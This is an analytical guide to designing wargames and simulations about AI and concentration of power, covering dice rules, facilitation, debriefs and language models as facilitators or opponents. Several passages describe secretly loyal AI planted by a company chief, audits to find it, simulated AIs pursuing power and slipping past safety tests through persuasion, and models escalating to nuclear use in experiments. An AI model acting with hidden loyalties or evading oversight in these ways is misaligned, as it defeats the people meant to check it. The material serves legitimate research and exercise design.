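The legislature has to act before the president gives too many bodies AI staff. A law proposed in the first turn takes effect in the third, when two bodies already have AI staff, so it holds the president at 88 percent, or 49 percent with a court ruling. A spending freeze that took effect after one turn would hold him at 69 percent, or 18 percent with a ruling. If the rules let him replace the staff of two bodies each turn, he would have three bodies in the second turn and the law would come too late in every session. The designers should calculate these effects before play. Otherwise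 they may report that legislatures can't stop AI-enabled coups when the result only reflects how slow they made the legislature in their game.

The weakest part of this model is its assumption that the bodies decide independently. Forethought observes that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to do so, and that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable. A better rule might raise or lower each body's chance of obeying depending on whether the previous one obeyed. The percentages would then depend on the order in which the president approached the bodies, and players could compete to influence that order.

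AI staff needn't be loyal to the president, either. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, so the example game gives each automated body an instruction card that ranks "obey the president" and "obey the law" in order of priority. If every card puts the law first, three automated bodies will refuse after a court ruling, and the seizure will fail because only two bodies remain. Automation can therefore block a seizure as well as enable it, depending largely on who writes the cards and who may read them. Ranking the law first is not always enough, though, because authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and Forethought also asks what an AI system should do then. The facilitator could introduce this problem by having the president's lawyers issue an opinion that contradicts the judge, then seeing what the players do about the cards.

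The rule for secret loyalty is different because the other players must not know about it. The chief executive of the leading company can use a private action to make the next model secretly obey him, which the facilitator records in a note. While human engineers still build the models, their representative also sees the note and can resign or testify. Once the company has automated its research, only the chief executive and the facilitator know. The rule is based on Forethought's claim that hidden loyalties would be hard to insert unnoticed today but easier once AI does the development work.

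The remaining defence is an audit, which a rival company could carry out. In the example game, an auditor finds the hidden loyalty if it has at least half as much compute as the developer. This rule crudely represents Forethought's worry that auditors with weaker AI might miss it. The second company has 25 percent of the compute and the leader has 40, so the second company can audit the leader's model. If the government merges the two, the merged company has 65 percent and its largest domestic rival has 10, so no company in the country can check the model. A president who merged them for efficiency or security would unintentionally remove this defence.

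The limit on actions can model Forethought's third concern, exclusive access to the best AI. If two actions a turn represent a leader's limited attention, a superhuman adviser could plausibly provide a third. A president who gained sole access in the second turn would have 11 actions over the game, while everyone else would have 8. The legislature could respond by demanding access for its own leader, which is one of the remedies Forethought suggests.

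### The people without a seat

Most of these games have players act as people who are already powerful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that power over AI is very unequal, so a game with few actors can still produce fairly plausible stories. They say that other actors barely affected outcomes in the early free-form games. They accept that others matter and recommend a larger wargame with many more actors when possible, but suspect that the extra actors might make only a marginal difference.

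The early games are weak evidence for that suspicion, because the facilitator decided whether an advocacy group's campaign changed anything. A facilitator who believed that only great powers and large companies mattered would tend to rule that it didn't. The structured game makes an outsider's position worse. A trade union has no researchers to assign, so it could never develop transformative AI, and none of the four scores measures its ability to stop work. Public anger can appear as a fall in global stability, but presidents and chief executives manage that score, and no player decides on the public's behalf what would calm the anger.

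Lux Capital's *No Man's Land* treats the public in a similar way. According to Lux Capital, voters may throw out the President if he fails to protect the country, but none of the eight players represents them. Smaller states can also end up as parties for the players to persuade. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, China failed to get economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. This may well be realistic, but a player representing only Brazil might have asked both sides for a better offer before giving in.

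The designers could still be right about the real world. The cost of chips and data centres is good evidence, independent of any game, that few organisations can build the most advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about who can stop those organisations. Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers until AI can replace them, so leaving these people out of a game distorts its early turns more than its late ones.

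In the example game, the union leader's power shrinks as people do less of the essential work. People do 90 percent of it in the first turn, then 70, 40 and 10 percent, and a strike stops whatever share they still do. The player faces a dilemma because the union should strike early, but that is when its members have the least reason to believe that anything is wrong.

This rule guarantees the union some influence, so a successful strike would prove little about real unions. A fairer test of whether the union needs its own player would keep the strike rule in every session and change only who decides when to strike. In five sessions a player would lead the union, and in another five the facilitator would make its strike decisions while the eighth player played another official. If the results were similar, the designers would have better grounds for dropping the union seat.

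Designers can include other people in their games, though ordinary workers don't appear even among the roles that Avin and colleagues list for their free-form games. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with AI and animal welfare, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for a gathering in Warsaw. It kept governments and AI companies but added animal farming companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. Participants negotiated in four rounds over three hours. The organisers still chose participants for their potential influence on the animal movement and assigned roles according to their expertise. That makes sense for planning a movement's strategy, but it would be a poor way to learn how a farm worker with no influence would respond to losing their job.

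## Modelling AI progress and AI systems as actors

The president in the example game can hand one part of the state to AI systems every turn. That rate depends on how capable the AI is and how quickly it improves, so the designers need rules for both. They must also decide whether the AI can have goals that its owner doesn't share.

### How research works in Intelligence Rising

The first structured version of Intelligence Rising had a branching technology tree. Each turn, players assigned their researchers, called "talent" in the game, to either research or development. Research opened technologies further along the tree, while development turned a technology into a product or capability. Players then rolled one die for each researcher on a project.

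Avin and colleagues found that the rapidly growing number of options could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, some took the first target that seemed good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. The designers attributed this partly to the game but suspected that real leaders might have the same trouble, especially if AI speeds up AI research. They may be right, although a real chief executive has a research department to help narrow the options.

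Later versions replaced the branches with two lanes, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. One lane is for AI that handles language and models the world, and the other is for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the highest of four levels, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that can together do the same work. Either one counts as radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

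Two lanes and four levels are easier to play than a branching tree, but they also let everyone see who is ahead, which probably makes the game feel more like a race. On a branching tree, two companies can be advanced in different ways and disagree about who is winning.

AI progress in the game can also speed up further progress. On one sample card in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a general language model gives its owner an extra researcher, and so an extra die. Some applications bring "concerns", which are harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

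Teams can research in public or in secret. Rivals can build on a published breakthrough, but the facilitator resolves secret work privately, and rivals have to spy to find out about it. In one online game, the player running Alphabet wanted to work secretly on a technology close to AGI, in breach of an international agreement, but didn't understand how secret actions worked and did it openly. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers. Alphabet had one researcher left, so it rolled a single die for AGI and failed. The facilitator thought afterwards that such an open breach was unrealistic. Anyone reading only the record of moves would wrongly conclude that the player had meant to breach the agreement openly.

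### The dice in the example game

Intelligence Rising counts a five or a six as a success. The example game counts only a six, because it covers a single year and progress should be harder. A project advances one step if at least one die shows a six. Each die misses five times in six, so with n researchers the chance of an advance is:

1 − (5/6)ⁿ

The leading company starts with six researchers, the second with four and the third with two. A company that has advanced twice has automated its own research, and it can advance only once per turn.

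| Researchers | Chance of an advance each turn | Research automated by end of turn 2 | By end of turn 3 | By end of turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 9% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 52% | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| 6 | 67% | 44% | 74% | 89% |

The last three columns matter most for the game's question. Once the leading company has automated its research, its engineers can no longer block a change to the model by resigning. The company starts with six researchers, which gives the engineers a 44 percent chance of losing this power within six months. With four, the chance would be 27 percent. If a report on the game finds that "the engineers acted too late", that result could therefore be due mostly to the number of researchers the designers chose.

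The dice also reduce the leader's advantage. The leader has 50 percent more researchers than the second company but can expect only about 28 percent more advances, because extra dice often produce a second six, which has no effect. In about 17 percent of turns, the second company advances and the leader doesn't. Designers who believe that small leads grow into large ones could instead let the leader add a researcher after every advance, like the card above.

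Resignations have a large effect under these rules. If two researchers leave the leading company for the second, the second moves ahead, 67 percent to 52. This gives the president a reason to keep the researchers happy, at least until AI systems can replace them.

### How fast AI improves

Designers set the pace of AI partly by choosing how much time each turn represents. According to CSER, each round of Intelligence Rising represents two years, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years. Adler writes that a 30-minute round of the AI Futures Project's exercise represents a few months, with AI improving at the pace of *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

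The makers of Intelligence Rising set AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. They later judged that the game's timeline had matched events up to 2024 reasonably well. This is evidence for the early part of the timeline only, and a timeline that is accurate about chatbots may still be wrong about later developments.

Avin and colleagues assume rapid AI progress in their role-play partly for practical reasons. Players can't realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, so transformative AI has to arrive while governments and companies still look familiar. Fast change also suits role-play and makes it more dramatic. Their most serious reason is that if AI does transform society within decades, leaders need to practise for it now.

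None of these reasons is evidence that AI will move fast. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree sharply about the timing, and they tell players about the bias at every debrief. This helps, but it comes too late to change how the speed affected play, and players who have just spent four hours failing to keep up will probably remember that better than the warning.

Measured progress has since made the fast timetable look less far-fetched. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a two-year turn, the slower rate would make tasks about 13 times longer and the faster one nearly 300 times longer. If the faster rate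 continues, two policy actions per turn are very few for that much change, and shorter turns make more sense. It is hard to tell whether the faster rate has continued, because in May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had already reached that length.

Institutions don't change as fast as AI models improve, either. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A game about power therefore needs separate rules for what AI can do and how quickly organisations use it. In the example game, the research dice determine AI's capabilities, and the president's limit of one body per turn controls the speed of adoption.

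Changing that limit can reverse the result, much as changing the legislature's speed can. If the president could automate only one body every six months, he would have one under AI control instead of two when the legislature's law took effect. After a hostile court ruling, his chance of seizing power would be 18 percent instead of 49, though the legislature had done nothing differently.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments regulate or plan early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Players had a real chance to act early, so it is informative that they seldom did. But how badly they suffered for waiting depended on the design.

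Companies that no player controls also affect the game. In the online game in which China attacked Alphabet, the teams had agreed to police AI research and expected AI progress to stop. The facilitator then told them that other companies would continue developing it. Real agreements have this weakness, but in the game the facilitator alone decided how serious it was, and no player could negotiate with those companies directly.

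A designer can model more than one speed of AI progress. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five written scenarios from two variables, one of which is whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly. The example game could likewise have a fast and a slow version, with the same roles and legal delays. Comparing them might show its designers that a court works at only one of the two speeds.

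### AI as a tool or a player

In Intelligence Rising, AI is a tool until the end of the game. It adds points to a team's scores, and the facilitator decides what it does. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one participant plays the AIs and draws their goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals (the ones people intended), misaligned goals, and mixtures of the two. When Adler played the role, he rolled dice for his character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

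A person playing the AI can find weaknesses that a dice roll would not reveal. In one session, the AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests failed to expose it because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A rule giving each test a 70 percent chance of success could have produced the same failure, but nobody would have learned why.

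As Adler says, he isn't a superintelligence, and a real one could probably make better plans than his. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but then the facilitator's opinion determines how strong the AI is. Persuasion was one of the main ways the AIs gained power in the session with the failed safety tests, but one participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

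The distribution of the AI's goals is also an assumption. Suppose a game sets these goals by drawing one card per session from a full deck in which three cards in ten are misaligned. Five sessions would produce 1.5 misaligned AIs on average, with a 17 percent chance of none. Because the deck sets these odds, the number of sessions with a misaligned AI is not evidence of how likely misalignment is. It may be better to choose the AI's goals deliberately and see how people respond to each kind.

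People also disagree about how many AIs one participant should represent. A reader of an account of that session argued that an AI's goals will come largely from its system prompt, so copies of one model could have thousands or even millions of different goals. On this view, one to four AIs is far too few. Someone from the game replied that it had included many goals, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. In the game, the enormous number of AIs in OpenAI's data centres had nearly the same prompt, and their designers meant them to work together. A few large factions therefore held nearly all the power, while the small ones could make trouble or warn others.

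The reply is convincing as long as a few companies own most of the computers and keep their AIs united. It is weaker when the public has access to the best models. The public had this access during one phase of the game. It changed little, but the same person thought it could have mattered if AI development had been paused.

The number of factions can matter even in a small game. If the president in the example game has automated three of the five bodies with a single model, he fails whenever that model refuses. If one of the three instead uses another supplier's model, which still obeys when the first refuses, he can succeed if both human bodies also comply. At 50 percent each, that gives him a 25 percent chance, so the second supplier helps him here, even though buying from two usually looks like a safeguard.

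The example game nevertheless treats AI as a tool that follows its instruction card and any hidden loyalty. The game is designed to explore whether people can stop a government, and an AI with its own ambitions would add a second threat. Players might unite against the AI and forget about the president. Treating AI as a tool also means the game can't show an AI playing the president and the legislature off against each other.

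Other designs give AI a much larger part. In the tabletop role-playing game The Treacherous Turn (*Downloads*, 2023), the players jointly portray a single AGI. The announcement *The Treacherous Turn is finished* recommends this as a way to look for holes in safety plans from the AI's side. The game suits that purpose well, but it is a poor way to study how governments and companies would react, because the facilitator controls the humans who oppose the AI. Language models can also play a game themselves, as three did in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), though they played national leaders rather than AI systems.

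### When the rules write the finding

Avin and colleagues report that in almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. This may reflect the game's rules as well as the players' ambition. According to the player slides for Intelligence Rising, teams must assign all their researchers every turn. If the early games had the same rule, nobody could have left researchers idle. Players may be able to move researchers to safety work, so the rule may not force anyone to race, but a fairer test of ambition would let a team do nothing.

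The ending of Intelligence Rising has a stronger effect of this kind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that more than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. If two systems each have an independent 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

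| Teams that deploy | All safe, if failures are independent | All safe, if failures are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |

In the last column, either every system is safe or none is. This would happen if all the companies used the same training method, so that their systems shared any hidden flaw. The truth is probably between this case and independent rolls, since companies copy each other's methods but make their own mistakes under pressure. With independent rolls, each of three systems would need about a 93 percent chance of being safe for all three to be safe as often as a single system with an 80 percent chance. Facilitators also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, so the 80 percent figure would vary between games.

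Separate rolls are therefore a serious problem for a game about power. If a government merged three developers into one national project, the chance of a good ending would rise from 51 to 80 percent, even if the president then used the project to dismiss the courts. The game would reward concentration of power because it models accidents but not tyranny. The rule also ignores the benefit of developers checking each other's systems, although a rival's audit is one of the few ways to find a hidden loyalty.

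The players' own decisions can still be useful evidence, such as how much safety research the teams did and whether they waited for each other, so the note-taker should write them down before anyone rolls. To compare a national project with several companies, the designers could replace the single good ending with two scores, one for whether the AI was safe and one for whether anyone outside the government could still stop the people who controlled the AI.

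## Running a session and ruling on what players attempt

In the example game, eight players each take two actions per half-hour turn. If the facilitator spends seven minutes of the turn on rulings, the 16 actions get an average of 26 seconds each. The facilitator therefore has to rule on most actions without discussion, to leave time for the few that could change who holds power.

### The turn cycle

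Most sessions follow a similar cycle. After a briefing, players negotiate, commit to their actions, and learn the results and how the world has changed. They repeat this until the story ends or time runs out, and then they debrief. Each turn of the example game has 3 minutes for describing the situation, 14 for negotiation, 4 for writing down actions, 7 for rulings and 2 for announcing the results.

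If more people come to Intelligence Rising, facilitators can add another technology company to the usual four teams. According to Axios, they can also cut the usual four to five hours to about three, though Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's makers, said their attempts at a shorter version hadn't worked. RAND's exercises take only two hours, but everyone in them advises the same President. D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame* took about 40 people through three rounds in an hour and a half. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player who had also spent more than six hours in the AI Futures Project's exercise thought they had learned roughly as much from the shorter game. However, the shorter game left at least one important conflict unresolved.

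Online sessions are easier to arrange, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that players tend to lose interest or work on their emails. This is a facilitator's observation rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible, because a player waiting for a ruling at a table can at least listen to the others. Online play leaves a better record, though. Several days after the online game of Intelligence Rising in which China attacked Alphabet, the player who ran Alphabet used the chat history to reconstruct his decisions.

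That game also shows what a briefing has to cover. Alphabet's player never understood how secret actions worked, while China's player had played before and used them from the first turn. A practice round, in which everyone submits one secret and one public action, would have taken five minutes. One of the two American players kept switching between what he thought a real administration would do and what an altruist who had infiltrated the government would do. The facilitator should tell players which of these approaches to take. In the example game, they should do what the person on the role sheet would do, because we learn nothing about courts if the president steps down out of kindness.

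During negotiation, players can promise each other anything, and the facilitator should keep the exact text of whatever they sign. In the online game, an American draft required China to give up a point of cyber power and promise not to hack anyone. China's player left that line out of the amended version, and the American player, who had to sign before the turn ended, didn't notice. China later attacked Alphabet's servers. If the facilitator had recorded only that the two countries signed an agreement, a reader would have thought that China broke it by hacking.

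Players then write down their actions and hand them in at the same time. Kenneth Payne used simultaneous moves for the nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. He argues that they make leaders anticipate a rival's move instead of reacting to it. Both sides may then escalate because each expects the other to back down. If players took turns, whoever went last could act without fear of a reply.

The rules should also say whether anyone may respond out of turn. When Alphabet tried to achieve AGI, the American team had already used both its actions. One of its players spent about two minutes frustrated, and only later realized that he could have announced an invasion of Alphabet and let the facilitator decide whether it was allowed.

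The facilitator resolves secret actions first, since they may change the public ones, and gives the results privately to the players who would know them. Everyone then hears the public results and any outside events. In a large game, another player can do some of the reporting. In *Watch the Skies!*, one player runs the global news network and writes hourly reports based on interviews with the others. The interviews also let players lie to the public, which would be useful in a game about power.

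### The government moves to seize the company

In the first turn of the example game, the president orders soldiers to take over the leading company's data centres, and the defence minister passes the order on. The chief executive sues. Under the rules, the court can't decide the case until the next turn, so the facilitator has to decide now whether the soldiers gain control of the machines.

The most consistent way to decide is by a fixed rule, for example that a seizure always succeeds if the defence minister passes on the order. Passing on the order would then have the same result in every session, and players could plan around the rule. But the designers would have decided in advance how much the company can resist, and the rule wouldn't cover a chief executive who tells his engineers to encrypt the model and leave the building.

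An opposed dice roll leaves the result open. Each side rolls a six-sided die and the higher number wins, with ties going to the defender. Of the 36 possible combinations, six are ties and each side rolls higher in 15, so the government, as the attacker, has a 42 percent chance of winning. If the facilitator adds one point to the government's roll, it also wins the six ties, which raises its chance to 21 in 36, or 58 percent.

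| Points added to the government's roll | Chance that the seizure succeeds |
|---|---|
| −1 | 28% |
| 0 | 42% |
| +1 | 58% |
| +2 | 72% |
| +3 | 83% |

In this session, the facilitator adds one point to the government's roll because the soldiers are armed and the guards aren't. Both sides roll a four, so the government wins 5 to 4 and controls the data centres when the lawsuit reaches the judge. Without the extra point, the company would have kept them.

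The rules did not require that point. Another facilitator might have decided that the lawsuit would make the soldiers hesitate and taken a point away instead, which would have given the same order a 28 percent chance of success. The difference grows over several sessions. The chance that the government takes the company in most of five sessions is 35 percent without the point and 65 percent with it. A report that the government "usually won" might therefore reflect the facilitator's opinion of how soldiers would behave.

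The note-taker can limit the damage by recording both dice and the added points, so that readers can find the sessions that the facilitator's points decided. A single point changes the result only when the dice tie, which happens in one roll out of six. The facilitator should also announce the points and the reason for them before rolling, so that nobody suspects the points were chosen to suit the roll.

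### Letting other people argue or decide

Structured argument lets the players contribute to that judgement. In a matrix game, as Hogan and Brennen describe it, players settle an action by giving reasons why it would or wouldn't succeed. The example game could add a point for each good reason in favour and subtract one for each good reason against. The president says the soldiers are armed and the company can't afford to lose its military contracts. The chief executive replies that the soldiers may fear prosecution and that only his engineers can run the machines. The reasons cancel out and the chance returns to 42 percent. The trade union leader then points out that her members operate the power supply, which lowers the chance to 28 percent.

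The facilitator might never have thought of the power supply, and the note-taker now has a list of what eight people believed would matter. However, the method gives a rifle and a contract equal weight, and it favors people who argue well. Limiting each side to two reasons would keep the chance of success between 17 and 72 percent. Even then, arguing about all 16 actions for three minutes each would take 48 minutes, so the facilitator should use this method only for contested actions that could change who controls the company, the state or the AI.

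A separate team of adjudicators protects against one person's odd opinions. Suppose three people each choose the points privately, and the facilitator uses the middle number. If each would independently give an unjustified point one time in five, the middle number would include one only about one time in ten, because at least two of the three would have to give it. The improvement is much smaller if all three come from the same organisation and share its view of governments. But the team would raise the staff of the example game from two to five, for only eight players. It makes more sense in a game with 40 players, where one facilitator can't follow everything.

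*The Endgame* relied on the facilitator's judgement alone. The designer who wrote about its preview noted that players had no resources to spend and no stated limit on what they could do in a turn. The OpenAI team, for example, could release a new model just by declaring that it had. This kept the rules short and gave players great freedom, but they couldn't tell what the facilitator would allow. After two rounds of grumbling, three players representing the public launched some sort of coup against the American government, and the conflict was still unresolved when the session ended. In a game about power, that was one of the most useful things to resolve, but the facilitator may not have had time. Another participant complained that there was time only for quick rulings.

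The example game combines these methods. Fixed rules cover votes, court dates and new laws, because the delays matter and players need to know them. Contested actions are settled by an opposed roll, with up to two reasons on each side. The facilitator decides everything else and writes down why. This is slower than using judgement alone and less consistent than a rulebook, but it leaves rulings open in the areas the designers understand least.

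### A ruling that the facilitator regretted

The online game that ended in an attack on Alphabet shows how much can depend on a quick ruling. The United States had led the effort for an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI. China then came close to winning through cyber power. The American team told Alphabet that it would ignore any research Alphabet did on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player pursued AGI instead, because his company had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, and he thought that if anyone was going to build AGI, Alphabet should.

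A player made a mistake about secret actions, so the facilitator treated the research as public and didn't let him change it afterwards. China used three points of hard power and seven of cyber power against Alphabet, and the game ended with an American nuclear strike and a Chinese-led world order.

The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the research secret, since its cyber capability was higher than the American government's. He thought he should have used dice to decide whether the attempt succeeded, but the move had surprised him.

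His ruling followed the rules, because the player had acted openly. But asking "Do you mean to do this openly?" would have taken a few seconds and exposed the misunderstanding.

If the facilitator had rolled dice, they would still have had to choose whom Alphabet rolled against, and that choice matters much more than the decision to roll. Suppose the roll works as in the example game, with one point added for each point of difference in cyber power. If Alphabet has one point more than the American government, it hides its research from Washington 58 percent of the time. But China, which launched the attack, was ahead of everyone in cyber power. If Alphabet is three points behind China, its chance of hiding the research from Beijing is only 8 percent.

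### The debrief

The players gave conflicting accounts of that game, which is a good reason to spend an hour on the debrief. The American player believed he had permitted work on cyber weapons only. China's player admitted that his attack both enforced the agreement and weakened a rival, and that he had used the negotiations to distract the Americans from his growing cyber power. Neither could have known the other's reasons from the moves.

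The debrief can also show that the rules caused a decision. The American player noticed that one team could win or everybody could lose, but that the teams couldn't all win together. He realised that he should prefer any winner to a disaster, but he didn't act on this because he thought it would spoil a competitive game, and he eventually backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI. From the record alone, this looks like a government risking a global disaster, but he did it partly out of politeness to the other players.

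In the example game, players spend the first ten minutes of the debrief writing down why they made their most important decision and what they thought the others were doing. They write this before the facilitator reveals the secret actions and instruction cards, because afterwards people tend to remember having suspected the truth. The facilitator then goes through the contested rulings, including the tied roll, and everyone says what they would have done next if the company had kept its data centres. Their answers are weaker evidence than actual moves, but they help show how much depended on one point.

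### Language models as facilitators and advisers

A language model can take over much of this work. In Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe, a model called the control does the facilitator's job. It sends each player the story so far, with a question about what they would do. An incomplete history can be used to keep secrets from a player. If several characters form a team, a designated leader combines their answers into one. The control then turns everyone's plans into a story about the next month or year. A person can take over any role, including the control's.

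Real crises include events that no leader ordered, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen got the control to invent such events by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions. Its poor stories usually repeated earlier events or included plans that the players hadn't made. Hogan and Brennen argue that this tendency to make things up, a fault in most uses of language models, makes open-ended games possible. Inventing a riot is reasonable, but if the control writes that the judge backed down, it takes a decision away from the person playing the judge. A facilitator can avoid this by settling the results first and asking the model only to describe them.

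Models have also had trouble following rules. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame experiment held in Norway in November 2025. When AI ran the whole game, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When AI assisted human players, it explained the rules well but applied them less reliably. Rewriting the rules in a structured format improved performance significantly, though the Centre gives no error rates. For the example game, it would be safer to have ordinary software count votes and turns, and have the model write the news.

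Using a model also doesn't automatically make rulings more consistent. Snow Globe deliberately randomises its output, so the same plans can lead to different results. But designers can have a model make the same ruling 20 times, which would be impractical with a human facilitator. If the government takes the data centres in 15 of the 20 stories, the designers learn that the model leans towards the government, but not how often real soldiers would succeed.

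Models can advise players too. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game designed jointly by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants, choosing from personalities such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist. Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four people responded, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents said their assistant seemed accurate, but only one participant had asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

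This participant also had by far the most experience writing instructions for AI. In a game about power, such a difference could matter as much as a role's resources. A president whose player is good with the assistant might beat a legislature whose players aren't, and the designers would wrongly conclude that presidents are stronger. Everyone should have the same assistant and some practice with it, unless the game is about unequal access to AI.

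### Language models as opponents

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested ChatGPT as an opponent in a five-turn game, with the model playing Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Each turn, the model had to make one national decision based on Russia's aims, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation. The NATO players had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority, or the alliance did nothing.

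When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video of the boarding. In response, some players wanted to continue while others urged restraint. Wolfe concludes that the model could create specific and difficult dilemmas, as a good human opponent would.

The model also made errors that a specialist would have avoided. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It justified a safety zone by citing a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors, but only lightly.

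Experts on Russia found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture, and its orders met none of the corruption, delays or confusion that real governments face. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly to the model's training on written texts. The lack of such obstacles matters even more in a game about power. If every ministry carries out the president's orders perfectly, nobody inside the state can delay or quietly refuse them, so some of the most important checks are gone before play begins. The test had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the experts could only judge whether the behaviour looked Russian.

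In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models responded significantly more aggressively than the experts. Their choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was worded, and they couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Hogan and Brennen cite a similar failure in a study where models chose from prewritten options, whereas in Snow Globe the leaders' instructions clearly affected how often war broke out. Models have changed a great deal since these experiments, so the comparison is mainly useful as a warning and as a design to repeat.

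Payne's own experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* used newer models but no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, far more than human players could provide in a debrief. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, and Payne also set out to examine whether they were.

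All the games included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and most of it resulted from random accidents that Payne had built into the game, which could replace a model's action with a more extreme one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser attack.

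Even when losing badly, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have contributed, because every contest produced a winner.

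GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Against the other models, it won six of eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with. Still, if models play the example game, knowing that it ends after four turns may distort how they play. The designers could run some games without telling the models which turn is the last, and see whether the president becomes less reckless.

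Wolfe's and Payne's tests used different models and different instructions, so it is hard to conclude from Wolfe's restrained Russia and Payne's nuclear powers that models are generally cautious or aggressive. Wolfe's model incurred a penalty for escalating, while Payne's models chose from a list in which most options were more aggressive than maintaining the status quo. In either test, a designer could get a different kind of leader by changing a paragraph of instructions.

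For the example game, the lack of concessions is the more serious problem. If a model plays the president and never gives way, court orders and strikes can succeed only by making the plan physically impossible, and anyone writing up the game would conclude that legal authority is useless. A person playing the president might back down because she is embarrassed, tired or worried about her reputation among the people in the room. These pressures differ from a real president's, but they make backing down possible.

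The choice of model can introduce other assumptions. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has Claude play Anthropic, GPT play OpenAI, Gemini play Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model play DeepSeek, while a three-tier jury judges their behaviour and updates the world each year. A company's model doesn't have the company's investors, board or legal duties, so if Claude shares its research in the game, that is evidence about Claude but very little evidence of what Anthropic would do.

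Games that mix one person with many models raise a similar problem for public use. *Rehearsing the future* already offers a free exercise of this kind, in which a single player deals with false information during an election. One reader, replying to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, urged the AI Futures Project to design its planned online exercise for any mix of people and models from the start. The designers could then also compare how often people and models obey the court when playing the president, by giving the role to a person in half the sessions and to a model in the other half and keeping everything else the same.

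## Writing branching stories and computer games about AI and power

A branching story or computer game has no facilitator, so its author has to decide every outcome in advance. Readers and players can learn a good deal from those outcomes about what the author thinks of power.

### How a branching story keeps track

A branching story consists of passages, usually a few hundred words long, that end in a choice. If the branches never rejoin, each two-way choice doubles the number of paths, so a story with ten choices in a row has 1,024 paths. The author has to write 1,023 passages that end in a choice and 1,024 endings. At 300 words each, that is about 614,000 words, and someone who plays once will read 3,300 of them.

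Most authors therefore let branches rejoin. Two readers who choose differently each get a passage of their own, then both continue to the same scene. Ten two-way choices need only 31 passages (ten shared scenes, twenty responses and one ending). But the choices soon stop mattering. A reader who threatens the legislature in one scene may find it friendly in the next, because the author wrote only one version of that scene.

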